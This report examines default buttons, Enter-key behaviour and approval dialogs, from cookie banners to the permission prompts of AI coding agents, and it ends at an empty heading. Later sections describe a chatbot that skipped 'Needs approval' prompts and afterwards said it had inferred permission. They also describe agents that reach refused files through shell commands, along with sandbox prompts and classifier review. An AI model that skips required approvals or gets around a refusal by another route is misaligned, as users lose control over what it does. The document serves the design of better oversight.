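Many websites put the option to refuse on a second page, behind a button such as "Manage options". This raises acceptance much more than colour does. Bielova's survey describes an experiment by Nouwens and colleagues (2020) in which 40 people in the United States accepted 55% of the time when both buttons were on the first page and 77% when the refusal was on the second. In a larger experiment by Habib and colleagues, with 1,109 people and an imitation shopping site, acceptance rose from about 60% to 90%. In *Cookie Disclaimers*, Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022) likewise found that turning the refusal into a link had by far the largest effect of the designs they tested, and highlighting Accept had a smaller one.

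Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) separate these effects best in *Designing Consent*. They had 563 people in the United States install a browser extension that showed one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, when they visited a new website. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. They could accept all cookies, reject them, open the settings or close the banner with an X. The extension passed their choices on to the websites where it could, so those choices had real consequences.

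During ordinary browsing, people accepted 61% of the time, rejected 14% of the time and closed the banner 22% of the time when "Settings" came first and no option was highlighted or hidden. The table gives the estimated effect of each change in percentage points:

| Change to the banner | Accept | Reject | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept placed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Reject placed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
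| Accept also highlighted | −0.7 | −1.4 | +2.1 |
| Reject also hidden | +1.7 | −9.3 | +6.0 |
| Accept also hidden | −43.1 | +6.5 | +32.5 |

Each "also" row gives the additional effect once the remaining option is in first place. Highlighting Accept had no detectable effect on acceptance. Hiding an option had a large effect on how often people chose it, but most of them closed the banner rather than choosing the option still visible.

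The habit of accepting was therefore weaker than it seemed. People accepted cookies when it took one click, but most stopped when it took two and they could close the banner with an X instead. By contrast, a second click hardly deterred anyone from getting past a browser warning. This is probably because people who saw a browser warning wanted to reach the site, whereas people who saw a cookie banner wanted it to go away, and closing it worked just as well as accepting.

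An approval dialog is closer to the browser warning, because the developer wants the command to run and closing the dialog stops it. Hiding Approve behind another click would therefore slow down every harmless request and might stop few harmful ones.

Moving first place from Reject to Accept raised acceptance by 3.4 points, which gives a rough idea of h, the share of unread answers that follow the highlight. If pre-selection had an equally small effect in approval dialogs, changing the default to Deny would prevent only about 0.3 of the ten wrong approvals possible in the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, and add about 34 wrong refusals. This may be too pessimistic, because being first in a list is not the same as being the button that Enter selects. But the 3.4-point effect is far below the 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found on average for yes-or-no choices, most of which people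 hadn't made hundreds of times before.

### Closing the dialog as a third habit

The outcome of closing a cookie banner is a default in the strict sense, because the person has made no choice. Participants in the study by Farronato and colleagues closed 22% of the baseline banners during ordinary browsing and 8% on the assigned websites. The rule for what closing a banner does therefore decided far more outcomes than the order or colour of the buttons did.

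Websites in the United States normally treat closing a cookie banner as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants believed that it rejected cookies, and 21.7% believed that it accepted them. Refusing is the safe result of closing an approval dialog and probably also the one people expect, which is a good reason to make the X refuse.

Closing banners became more common by about two percentage points a day during the week. Farronato and colleagues think this was probably because participants were losing interest in the study, rather than because of fatigue from repeated banners. They tested for fatigue by showing some people a banner at most once every ten minutes and others at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but their choices did not detectably differ. The test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points,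 and both groups saw far fewer prompts than a busy user of a coding agent does.

Farronato and colleagues recommend a banner that shows every option and treats closing it as acceptance, which is best for consumers in their model because most people are willing to accept. That default would be unusual in a security tool. Lin (2026), in an updated version of *Designing Consent*, describes the approach more generally as defaulting to the majority's preference, and adds a survey in which Europeans had similar attitudes to Americans. For approval dialogs, the majority rule would favour Approve. Like choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of, it ignores how much harm a wrong approval can do.

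### Whether a safe default breaks the habit

Graßl et al., in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, come closest to moving a default against an existing habit. In two preregistered experiments, they tested pre-selecting an answer, highlighting one and hiding one. In the first, all three designs favoured accepting cookies. Most of the 228 participants agreed to everything whether or not the design pushed them to, so a default could have little effect.

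In the second experiment, with 255 people, the designs favoured refusing. Pre-selecting the refusal and hiding the acceptance both led more people to refuse, while highlighting the refusal made no substantial difference. A safe default could therefore still influence people with years of practice at accepting cookies, at least during a single session. On average, participants accepted 93.8% of the time in the first experiment and 53.2% in the second.

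Bielova suggests that these averages may differ because people who keep seeing designs that favour acceptance become more willing to accept. But the lower average includes banners that hid the accept option or pre-selected refusal, so it would be lower even if repeated exposure had no effect. In pilot tests, Farronato and colleagues found no sign that seeing one banner design affected people's answers to later banners.

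None of these experiments followed people for weeks after a default had moved, so we can only infer how long the effect lasts. In the scanner, attention dropped the second time a warning appeared, and in the phone experiment people heeded warnings less over three weeks. If a developer notices a pre-selected Deny mainly because it is new, the benefit could wear off after a handful of dialogs, which some coding agents would produce in a few minutes. The developer would then know where Approve is and click it as automatically as before.

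The protection against stray key presses and unanswered requests doesn't depend on attention, so it should last.

The browser warnings suggest that when people click deliberately, they keep following a recommendation if it is usually right. If only one request in 100 is harmful, a Deny default on every request is wrong 99 times in 100. If the agent pre-selected Deny only for a small group of commands, such as deletions with no backup, and one in five of those was harmful, the default would be wrong four times in five. That still compares poorly with the malware warnings, but it gives the developer much more reason to check the command before overriding the default.

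## The Enter key, keyboard focus and button position

A default button protects people from stray key presses only if Enter does what the designer expects, and what Enter does varies between systems. Keyboard focus, usually marked with an outline, may be on a different button from the default, and people can lose data if they assume Enter will activate the outlined button.

### What each key does

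Suppose the folder dialog opens on a Mac with Delete as the default button. The developer decides to keep `old-data`, presses Tab until a blue ring surrounds Cancel, and presses Return. This deletes the folder, because Return on macOS activates the main coloured button wherever the focus is, as *using the keyboard to navigate on macOS* explains. The developer should have pressed Space, which activates the button with the ring, or Escape, which cancels.

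This surprises people who are used to Windows. In an Apple support thread, *Use keyboard to select non-default option in dialog* (2023), a Mac user moved the focus ring to "Don't Save" and found that Enter still saved the file. The ring doesn't always start on the default button. *Inconsistent keyboard UX on macOS* describes a dialog that, before macOS Tahoe, opened with Save as the default and the ring on "Don't Save", so Enter saved the work and Space discarded it.

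On Windows, the same key presses would have kept the folder. Microsoft's *How to set focus in a dialog box* uses the Run dialog as an example. The dialog opens with focus on a text box and OK as the default, so typing goes into the box and Enter activates OK. If the user tabs to another button, Enter activates that button instead. If focus then moves to something other than a button, Enter activates OK again.

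On the web, the page's designer decides most of this. *Dialog (Modal) Pattern*, from the web's main standards body, W3C, recommends moving focus into the dialog when it opens, generally to the first element that can take it. Tab then cycles through the dialog's controls, and Escape closes it. A web button with focus usually responds to both Enter and Space, but when Scheuhammer (2017) tried one in Firefox and Safari on a Mac, only Space worked. Pressing Enter in a form's text field normally activates the form's first submit button. If the folder dialog had a box for explaining a refusal, a developer who typed "keep this" and pressed Enter could delete the folder.

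In a terminal, a prompt may be a single line of text, such as `Delete old-data? [y/N]`. The capital letter marks the default, so pressing Enter alone means no. With `[Y/n]` it means yes, as when the Debian package manager apt asks whether to continue with an installation. The capital is only a label, so the programmer has to make the code match it. Some prompts don't mark their default. When SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, asks whether to trust an unfamiliar server, pressing Enter alone counts as no. A prompt can also have no default and repeat until the user types an answer. Other prompts are menus in which the arrow keys move a highlight and Enter picks the highlighted line. The default is the line highlighted at the start.

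| System | Enter | Space | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Activates the default button, even if another button has focus | Activates the button with focus | Cancels |
| Windows | Activates the button with focus, or the default if focus is elsewhere | Activates the button with focus | Cancels |
| Web | Usually activates the button with focus; in a text field, may submit the form | Activates the button with focus | Closes the dialog, if the designer follows the W3C pattern |
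| Terminal, one-line prompt | Gives the capitalised answer | Types a space | Usually does nothing useful; Ctrl+C stops the program |

### The Jenkins bug

The developers of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, changed what Enter did when they replaced the browser's confirmation dialogs with their own. Nord reported in *hitting enter in a new dialog uses the default action* that a user could select Cancel, press Enter and still remove an access token, because Enter triggered the default action. In versions before 2.415, pressing Enter with Cancel selected would have kept the token.

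This user had read the question, made the right choice and moved the focus to the right button. A tester who used a mouse would never have seen the problem. Nord called it an accessibility issue that could lead to data loss, since people who can't use a mouse have to rely on the keyboard.

If Cancel had been the default, the same bug would have been much less harmful. A user who selected the remove button and pressed Enter would have found the token still there and tried again. A safe default can limit the damage from software bugs as well as user mistakes.

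In *Keyboard navigation*, a message to a GNOME mailing list, George (2001) recalled a program for controlling laboratory equipment that sometimes paused, for instance when something was running low, and asked whether to stop or continue. Users who tabbed to Cancel and pressed Enter complained that the machine had continued anyway. George understood the problem only after watching them do it, and then changed the toolkit so that the default button moved with the keyboard focus, as it does on Windows.

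### What the platform guidelines recommend

Apple, Microsoft, GNOME, the W3C and Red Hat all publish current advice on dialogs that confirm a destructive action:

| Guideline | Advice on Enter or initial focus |
|---|---|
| Apple's *Alerts* | "you don't want to make a Cancel button the default button"; have no default if people should read the alert |
| Microsoft | "By default, no default button is set"; the developer may choose one |
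| GNOME's *Dialogs* | Return should not activate an action that is "irreversible, destructive or otherwise inconvenient"; have no default if no button is suitable |
| W3C | "it may be advisable to set focus on the least destructive action" |
| Red Hat's *Dialog* | "place focus on the least destructive action" |

The W3C and Red Hat rules concern focus, not the default button, but on the web a button with focus usually responds to Enter. A designer who follows either rule and puts the initial focus on Cancel has therefore made Cancel the default, which Apple advises against. None of the five pages cites an experiment to support its rule.

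An earlier version of Apple's *Alerts* suggested the opposite: making Cancel the default so that people had to choose the destructive button intentionally. The advice probably changed in February 2024, when the page's change log records new guidance on default and Cancel buttons.

In *Making the correct button the default button?*, a discussion among Mac developers, Hanson (2004) said that Apple's standard for more than a decade, a period that includes the 1997 release of Mac OS 8, had been to make the option safest for the user's data the default. Hanson attributed the standard to Apple's own research but gave no results. In the same discussion, Hutchings (2004) read Apple's guidelines as strongly discouraging Cancel as the default, and pointed out that even emptying the trash defaulted to OK.

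Apple makes an exception when people deliberately choose Empty Trash. Return can then confirm the action, because Apple considers the convenience more important than another reminder that the action is destructive. This exception doesn't fit the folder dialog, because the agent, not the developer, chose `old-data`.

Microsoft's advice has varied too. *Confirmations*, written for Windows 7, made "don't proceed" the default for risky actions and security questions, and "proceed" for routine ones. *Guidelines for message dialogs*, which covers a dialog type Microsoft has since deprecated, recommended making the default whatever the designer most wanted the user to do. In its example, a dialog about access to the user's location, the default was Allow. In *dialogs and flyouts*, the default in a sample "Delete this item?" dialog is Close.

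Even if a dialog has no default button, pressing Enter may activate Delete if keyboard focus starts there. Developers therefore need to check which button has focus when the dialog opens.

In *Where to Put Focus When Opening a Modal Dialog*, Roselli (2025) warns against any blanket rule. When people have to make a choice, Roselli recommends focusing on whatever would leave them no worse off. In many cases this is the close button, which Roselli thinks should always be the least destructive option. But declining by accident can also do harm. Declining is the safe answer when a dialog asks to delete `old-data`, but it may be the wrong one when the dialog asks to back it up.

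### Cancel as the default or no default at all

In 2001, people on GNOME's usability mailing list argued over what Enter should do in a dangerous dialog. GNOME programs often made the least dangerous button the default. Rogers (2001), in *Default button in dialogs*, complained that this made dialogs awkward to use from the keyboard, because Cancel had two shortcuts, Enter and Escape, while OK often had none. Rogers also pointed out that at the command line, Enter means "apply what I've just typed".

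A few months after that complaint, Rogers suggested having no default in dangerous dialogs, though the complaint could have been an argument for making OK the default. Since Enter usually closes a dialog and performs the action, people might press it, see the dialog close and wrongly believe that the action had happened. Rogers thought this was particularly serious when the action was dangerous. For example, someone who thinks they have erased a disk before giving it away may hand over all their files.

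Nickell (2001) agreed in *Keyboard navigation* and added that designers should want to interrupt people who are about to do something like format a disk. George thought that Enter should probably do nothing if it could cause damage, because people often press it by mistake. They could still tab to OK and press Space, or use a shortcut such as Alt+O, both of which would be much harder to do by accident.

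Mac developers had the same argument. Hutchings once had to confirm erasing a disc three times because he pressed Return out of habit as soon as the dialog appeared, and Return cancelled. He argued that with no default, pressing Return would have done nothing and he would only have had to reach for the mouse. Hanson preferred a safe default but, in *How to avoid a Windows interface on OS X?* (2002), said he could live with having none. Neither wanted Return to carry out an operation that people couldn't undo, and Hutchings's example shows that a Cancel default did stop him from confirming a dialog he hadn't read.

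Other designers have since favored having no default. *confirmation dialog*, a copy of an article by the usability firm Nielsen Norman Group, says that No could be the default but that it is probably best to have none. Blender's *Human Interface Guidelines/Dialogs*, written for developers of the 3D graphics program, rules out a default whenever the dialog is the only protection against losing data.

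The argument about silent cancellation is weaker in one way for an agent's dialog, because the agent can report that the command did not run, so the developer is less likely to believe that the folder has gone. But the argument is stronger in another way, because a stray Enter that refuses the deletion may lead the agent to look for another way to complete the task, based on an answer the developer never meant to give. If the dialog has no default button, a stray Enter leaves it open and the agent keeps waiting.

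The best argument for a Cancel default is about people who answer deliberately but without reading the dialog. If they behave like the people in the organ donation experiments, having no default would let through nearly as many harmful requests as pre-selecting Approve. Nickell expected people to read a dialog that interrupted them, but research on habituation suggests they would soon learn to click Delete instead of pressing Enter.

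Having no default button is therefore better against stray key presses, since it avoids both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. It is less clear whether it is better against habitual answers. Nobody in these discussions had compared the two designs by counting mistakes, and Farronato and colleagues' results on cookie banners suggest that any effect on people used to clicking through dialogs would be small.

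### Button order, colour and labels

Assigning the Enter key to the safe button doesn't protect people who click the wrong one. *Correct button placement in confirmation dialogs on Mac OS X* gives a first-hand account of this in Microsoft Entourage. The user meant to delete one email but had selected a whole folder. The program asked for confirmation, with Cancel as the default. The user noticed the mistake and tried to cancel by clicking the left button, where Mac programs usually put Cancel. In this dialog that button was Delete, and the folder was permanently deleted.

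Platforms disagree about which side is which:

| Platform | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Cancel | The action |
| GNOME | Cancel | The action |
| Windows | The action | Cancel |

GNOME puts Cancel first so that people come across it before the action button. Microsoft puts the action button first. Either order can work if programs on the same system are consistent, but an agent that uses one layout everywhere will show some users an unfamiliar order.

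On a Mac, making Cancel the default can also move it to the right, where people expect the action button, as in Entourage. According to Apple's developer page *buttons*, the first button in an alert's list appears on the right and responds to Return, so listing Cancel first changes both its position and its key. Apple's design advice has the same conflict, since it places default buttons on the right and Cancel buttons usually on the left. Developers can avoid this by assigning the keys separately from the button order.

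Colour is a separate choice. Apple recommends its destructive style, which is red, for a destructive action that people did not deliberately choose. The agent's deletion fits that description well. But red has little effect if a dialog uses it every time, and people with some forms of colour blindness may not notice it.

Most guidelines prefer labels that name the action. Apple points out that "OK" could mean "go ahead" or merely "I understand", and recommends verbs such as Erase or Delete. Microsoft generally agrees in its Windows 7 guide, but warns that someone who has just chosen to uninstall a program will click Uninstall in the confirmation without reconsidering. It suggests "Uninstall anyway", which hints that there is a reason to stop. Failing that, it recommends Yes and No, because people then have to read the question.

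Yes and No buttons can lead to mistakes when people misread the question, as many probably did when Chandrashekar and colleagues added a "NOT" to theirs. Their experiment is the most relevant one on labels, but it varied the question and not the buttons, so it doesn't show how many accidental deletions would be prevented by labeling the buttons Delete and Cancel.

The evidence on button order and colour is just as indirect. The cookie-banner studies measured how often people accepted or refused, not how often they clicked a button by mistake. The Entourage story is a single case, but it shows that a safe default and a safe layout are different things.

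A good label can't make up for a vague question. In its guide, Microsoft criticises one of its own Internet Explorer dialogs, which made No the default but didn't explain what was risky about the page. Microsoft concluded that the warning was unlikely to stop anybody and would only make users feel bad about continuing.

### Key presses meant for something else

GNOME tells designers to open a dialog only in immediate response to something the user has done. Agents can't follow this rule, because they ask for permission whenever they reach a command that needs it. By then the developer may be typing in another part of the same window.

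Suppose the developer types five characters a second and takes one second to notice the dialog, so that five key presses reach it before then. If one key press in 40 is Enter, about 12% of dialogs that open during typing will receive an accidental Enter. These numbers are made up, but a problem that is rare for a single dialog could become common for somebody who sees hundreds.

Attackers can also cause such key presses on purpose. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a web page Ruderman built that asked visitors to type the word "only", supposedly to prove they were human. When they typed the "n", the page tried to install software, which made the browser open a dialog. The "y" then activated the Yes button. Another version asked people to double-click on a spot where the Yes button was about to appear. The first click opened the dialog and the second landed on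 Yes. Ruderman noted that advanced users were the most vulnerable, because they type and double-click faster than they can react to a surprise.

In 2011 Mozilla fixed a similar flaw in Firefox that it rated critical. If someone held down Enter on a malicious page, perhaps as part of a game, the page could open a download dialog and the held key would activate Open.

An attacker who plants instructions for a coding agent in a file usually can't see when the developer is typing, so an attack would be harder to time. The developer could still approve a request by accident.

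Firefox responded to Ruderman's attack by disabling the install button for the first three seconds. People who installed many extensions found this annoying, and some set the delay to zero. They thought the countdown was meant to make them read the dialog, and one of them commented on Ruderman's page that a line explaining its real purpose would have helped. Ruderman later had doubts too, pointing out in *Replace delay in security dialogs with something else* that a delay doesn't protect people who aren't looking at the screen and may not suit disabled users. Another contributor added that the countdown confused people using screen readers because it changed the text inside a disabled button. Ruderman suggested requiring a special key combination instead, such as Ctrl+Shift+E.

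Later delays were shorter and less visible. Swan's *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, a Mozilla bug report from 2017, records a half-second delay for Firefox's permission prompts. One contributor would have preferred a full second and called the earlier two-second delay ridiculous. They saw no need for the button to look disabled, since anyone responding to a genuine prompt would take time to reach it anyway. They also thought the safe button could work immediately.

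The bug let a site open a permission prompt, cover it with another window, and close that window just before the user clicked, so that the click landed on Allow. Firefox's developers therefore restarted the delay whenever the prompt's window became active again. Restarting the delay would also help when an agent's dialog opens while the developer is using another program, because the click that brings the agent's window to the front could land on Delete.

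Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, uses a different rule to keep people who double-click from accidentally accepting a permission prompt that appears after the first click (*Add double-click protection to bubbles*). The code in *input_event_activation_protector.cc* (2018) ignores clicks until the system's double-click interval, often about half a second, has passed since the prompt appeared. It also ignores any click that follows the previous one by less than that interval, so a burst of rapid clicks has no effect until the user pauses. It always ignores repeats from a key held down, and it treats other key presses like clicks unless the developer exempts them.

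When somebody is typing, waiting for a pause works better than a fixed delay. In the example, a half-second delay would cut the share of dialogs that receive an accidental Enter only from about 12% to 6%, because the developer would still be typing when the delay ended. If the dialog instead ignored every key press until the keyboard had been idle for half a second, none of the five would get through. A person who has read the dialog would have almost no extra wait.

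Dialogs that ignore early key presses can still fail to prevent accidental approval. *CVE-2024-0742 Mozilla* (Cascella, 2024) describes a flaw in which an incorrect timestamp let people activate or dismiss some Firefox prompts by accident. Mozilla recorded another flaw, CVE-2024-11697, in which an attacker could get someone to open a harmful file by asking them to press Enter twice. These dialogs should therefore still have a safe default or no default.

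Terminals need a different fix because characters typed before a prompt appears may wait in a buffer. The program then reads them as the answer, no matter how long it waits before accepting one. It has to discard any buffered input before showing the prompt.

### Rewriting the folder prompt

A bad version of the folder dialog might look like this:

```
Are you sure?
The agent wants to run a command.

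Permission:  Always allow

                      [ No ]   [ Yes ]
```

Yes is blue, has the focus and responds to Enter as soon as the dialog opens. A better version for a Mac would be:

```
Delete the folder old-data?
Permanently deletes 214 files. No other copy found.

Command:         rm -r old-data
Agent's reason:  No program in the project opens this folder.
Permission:      Allow this time

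                      [ Cancel ]   [ Delete ]
```

The Delete button is red, and neither button is the default. Focus starts on the title, so pressing Enter does nothing. Pressing Escape cancels. The dialog ignores keys and clicks until the developer has gone half a second without pressing a key or clicking. If the developer cancels, the agent reports that it deleted nothing.

| Change | Reason | What supports it |
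|---|---|---|
| The title names the action and the folder | People can't judge a request they can't identify | Practice, including Microsoft's criticism of its own vague warning |
| The possible loss comes before the agent's reason | People may give more weight to what they consider first | An experiment on choosing light bulbs, by analogy |
| Delete and Cancel replace Yes and No | The buttons make sense even to people who misread the question | An experiment on the wording of survey questions, indirectly |
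| Enter does nothing | A stray key press neither deletes the folder nor sends the agent a refusal | Practice, and George's observations in the laboratory |
| Cancel is on the left | Mac users expect it there | Practice, and the Entourage case |
| Delete is red, and no button is blue | Nothing suggests that the designer recommends deleting | Practice; studies of highlighting found small or no effects |
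| The permission starts at "Allow this time" | One approval doesn't cover later deletions | Experiments on defaults in general, though none on this menu |
| The dialog waits for a pause in typing or clicking | The developer has time to see the question | Working attacks show the need, but the length of the pause is a judgment |

Putting the focus on the title departs from the W3C's advice for irreversible actions, which is to put it on Cancel. But the W3C also recommends putting the focus at the top when a dialog has a lot to read, partly because this makes it easier to follow with a screen reader. A designer who is more worried about habitual approvals than accidental refusals could reasonably choose Cancel.

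Starting keyboard focus on the title makes it slower to approve from the keyboard. The developer has to press Tab three times, past the permission menu and Cancel, and then Space. A shortcut with a modifier key, such as Command+D, would reduce this to one step and still be hard to press by accident. A single letter would not be safe, as Ruderman's "only" attack showed. Even with a shortcut, this design would be a nuisance for every request to read a file, so it makes sense to keep it for actions that people can't easily undo.

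In a terminal, the same prompt could fit on two lines:

```
Permanently delete old-data (214 files, no other copy found)?
Type d to delete or c to cancel, then press Enter:
```

Neither letter is capitalized because there is no default. If the developer presses Enter alone, the program asks again. The program also discards anything typed before the question appeared, since a leftover "d" followed by Enter would delete the folder.

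## Defaults in the permission prompts of AI agents

Advice about Enter and keyboard focus matters only once a dialog has opened. With an AI agent, other settings determine whether one opens, and their defaults differ widely between coding agents. One agent may ask before running `rm -r old-data`, another may run it immediately, and a third may pass the decision to a second model.

### What each agent does before anyone changes a setting

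Two surveys from 2026 compare these starting points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, covers 21 agents in use as of April. Fifteen ask for approval while they work, and 16 let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong and colleagues, looks more closely at how six coding agents handle files and commands.

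The table draws on both surveys and, for Claude Code, on Anthropic's later documentation. Copilot CLI is GitHub's terminal agent, Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Aider is an open-source terminal agent.

| Agent | Before the user changes anything | How the user can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On several plans, a second model reviews actions; elsewhere, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network access | Saved approvals, allow rules, and modes that prompt less or not at all |
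| Codex | Works freely inside a sandbox and asks before going beyond it | Saved approvals for particular commands; review by a model for the whole session |
| Copilot CLI | Asks about commands and requires trust for each directory | Approval for the session, settings for each tool, and a mode without prompts |
| Cursor | Edits files without asking and asks about shell commands | A list of allowed commands; an Auto-Run mode |
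| Aider | Has no sandbox | An option that answers most prompts with yes |

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a command can read, change or connect to. Wang and colleagues classify Codex as closed by default because its sandbox keeps the agent in its workspace and off the network. Zhong and colleagues list Codex among the agents that allow all writes inside the project. Both descriptions can be right, but the second matters more for `old-data` because that folder is inside the project. Codex would probably delete it without opening a dialog, unless one of its roughly 120 shell-command rules caught the command first.

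Sandboxes also produce prompts. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex and Cursor can ask to run it again outside. The task has stalled by then, and approving is the obvious way to resume it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts of this kind push people to turn the sandbox off.

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described Claude Code's default permissions as "purposefully conservative", because the agent asked before every file write and shell command. The announcement introduced an optional auto mode, in which a model that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews the agent's actions. In August 2026, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider, according to an article by Hyrax.

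In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The new default comes closer to doing so, but the user's permission rules, except very broad allow rules, still apply before the classifier evaluates an action.

If nothing else sets the mode, a session in the terminal or VS Code starts in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the agent then asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Pressing Shift+Tab once in the terminal switches from Manual to the mode that accepts file edits, in which the dialog about `old-data` would generally not appear. The status bar shows the change, but the developer has to notice it. Pressing Shift+Tab by accident can therefore prevent later dialogs from opening, rather than answering a single dialog as an accidental Enter would.

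A cautious default doesn't prevent harm by itself. Wang and colleagues trace every public incident in their collection to open systems, which allow everything by default. But in the larger collection by Zhong and colleagues, 97 of the 290 reports concern Claude Code and 61 concern Codex, neither of which Wang and colleagues class as open. These counts can't be used to rank the products by safety, because popular products attract more reports and some of the users in these reports had turned the prompts off.

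### When "Needs approval" doesn't ask

The name of a setting can also mislead. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot, which offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the chatbot had marked the request as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. No setting made the chatbot ask every time.

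An unsent draft is easy to delete, so skipping the prompt did little harm here. But a person who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a prompt, and without one might assume that nothing had happened.

Michael and Roesner also found opposite defaults within ChatGPT. Its ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without requiring approval. Codex made the choice to hand decisions to a model clearer, because automatic review was off by default and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. The setting applied to every tool in the session, though, so a user couldn't have a model review file edits while personally answering requests to send email.

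### Which answer Enter gives and how long a yes lasts

In releases from 2025, Claude Code and Codex showed their terminal prompts as menus with a plain Yes highlighted, so pressing Enter approved the command once. This is convenient for running a familiar test, but for `rm -r old-data` it goes against GNOME's rule that Enter should not trigger anything irreversible.

Aider's source code from the same year also made yes the usual default. A prompt ended in "[Yes]", and pressing Enter alone counted as agreement. The `--yes-always` option answered prompts with yes for the user, except those for shell commands. Shell commands needed an explicit yes, so Aider answered no to them.

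The exception made Aider refuse to run shell commands when it had been left to work alone. It did not protect people who pressed Enter without reading the prompt, because Enter still meant yes. A stricter rule for shell commands would have to cover the Enter key as well.

The other answers in these menus can matter more than the highlighted one because their effects last longer. Zhong and colleagues show a Codex prompt from a test in which they asked the agent to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. One answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so a user who chose this answer would also be approving later edits without seeing their contents.

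Permissions tend to grow over a session. Copilot CLI can remember an approval for the rest of the session, and Claude Code can save one beyond the session. Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any support for reducing permissions once they have grown, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings, and none that showed users how far a session's permissions had expanded. Users can remove a saved rule by editing Claude Code's settings, but they have to remember that the rule exists.

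A plain Yes is therefore the least harmful approving answer to highlight. It can still allow the agent to delete a folder, but it doesn't also approve the next request.

### Requests that nobody answers

An ordinary approval prompt pauses the agent until somebody responds. Anthropic described this as a drawback of Claude Code's earlier default, since a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Waiting keeps `old-data` safe, but it can also leave the agent idle for hours before it runs a harmless test.

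Claude Code also has a `dontAsk` mode, in which it refuses actions that would otherwise need a prompt. This suits unattended work because the agent can carry on with whatever the rules already allow. Since the default is to refuse immediately rather than wait, the agent may try another approach before the developer returns.

Companies that build Claude Code into their own software can supply their own approval dialog through a function that the agent calls when it needs an answer. But Anthropic warns that in some modes, including auto mode, Claude Code can approve an action before it calls that function. Users might therefore never see the dialog, even if it was carefully designed to have no default button and to refuse the action when time runs out. Testing the dialog alone wouldn't reveal this problem, so developers would need to start the agent in each mode they support and check which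 actions reach the dialog.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, rules on an agent's built-in tools failed to cover its shell commands. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file with its built-in tool could still display it with the command `cat`. Refusing access to a folder by default protects it only if the refusal covers every way the agent could reach it.

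### What approval rates of 93% and 97% can tell us

Anthropic reported that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure Flowhat (2026) quotes from the company's account of auto mode. In August 2026, the company put the rate at 97%. These rates are consistent with people approving without reading, but also with careful users whose agent rarely asks to do anything it shouldn't.

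If one request in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of prompts. In the earlier worked example, with Approve pre-selected, people left 80% of prompts unread and let through 7.6 of ten harmful requests. They approved 95.8% of prompts overall. This is only about three points below the perfect reviewer's approval rate, even though they stopped about a quarter of the harmful requests and the perfect reviewer stopped all of them.

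As further evidence, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. People are evidently willing to say no to the agent. But attention may not be the only reason for the gap. A plan contains many decisions that a developer might want to change, and rejecting it may simply be a way of asking for a revision, whereas a single command leaves less to disagree with.

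The share of dangerous commands that people block is a more useful measure. Hyrax reports a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these figures are representative, people let through 86% of dangerous commands, more than the 76% in the worked example.

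The drop over a session is consistent with habituation, although later prompts might also have been harder to judge. The comparison with the classifier is incomplete without the number of harmless commands each side blocked. A reviewer could stop every dangerous command by refusing everything, but developers wouldn't want to work with such a reviewer.

Approval rates also leave out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic said the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reported that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because these programs can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses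 permission prompts.

The 97% figure covers only the questions the agent still asks, so it excludes the many actions that people using these settings have approved in advance.

### What developers report

Developers' own accounts support the idea that attention falls with practice. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

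The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Some look for one detail, with 31.8% checking the file named in the request and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. This can work if the detail is the right one, but someone who recognizes the name `old-data` may still miss that the command deletes the folder instead of archiving it.

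Many respondents distinguish between actions that are easy and hard to undo. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an agent to read than to do other things. Deletion made 69.2% of respondents less willing to approve, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. A controlled or isolated environment made 82.2% of respondents more willing to approve.

The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also measure intentions, not how often people wary of deletion still click Yes.

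Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they trust the agent. If an agent offers "don't ask again" as the default after ten approvals, it may turn ten hurried answers into a permanent rule.

### What the incident reports add

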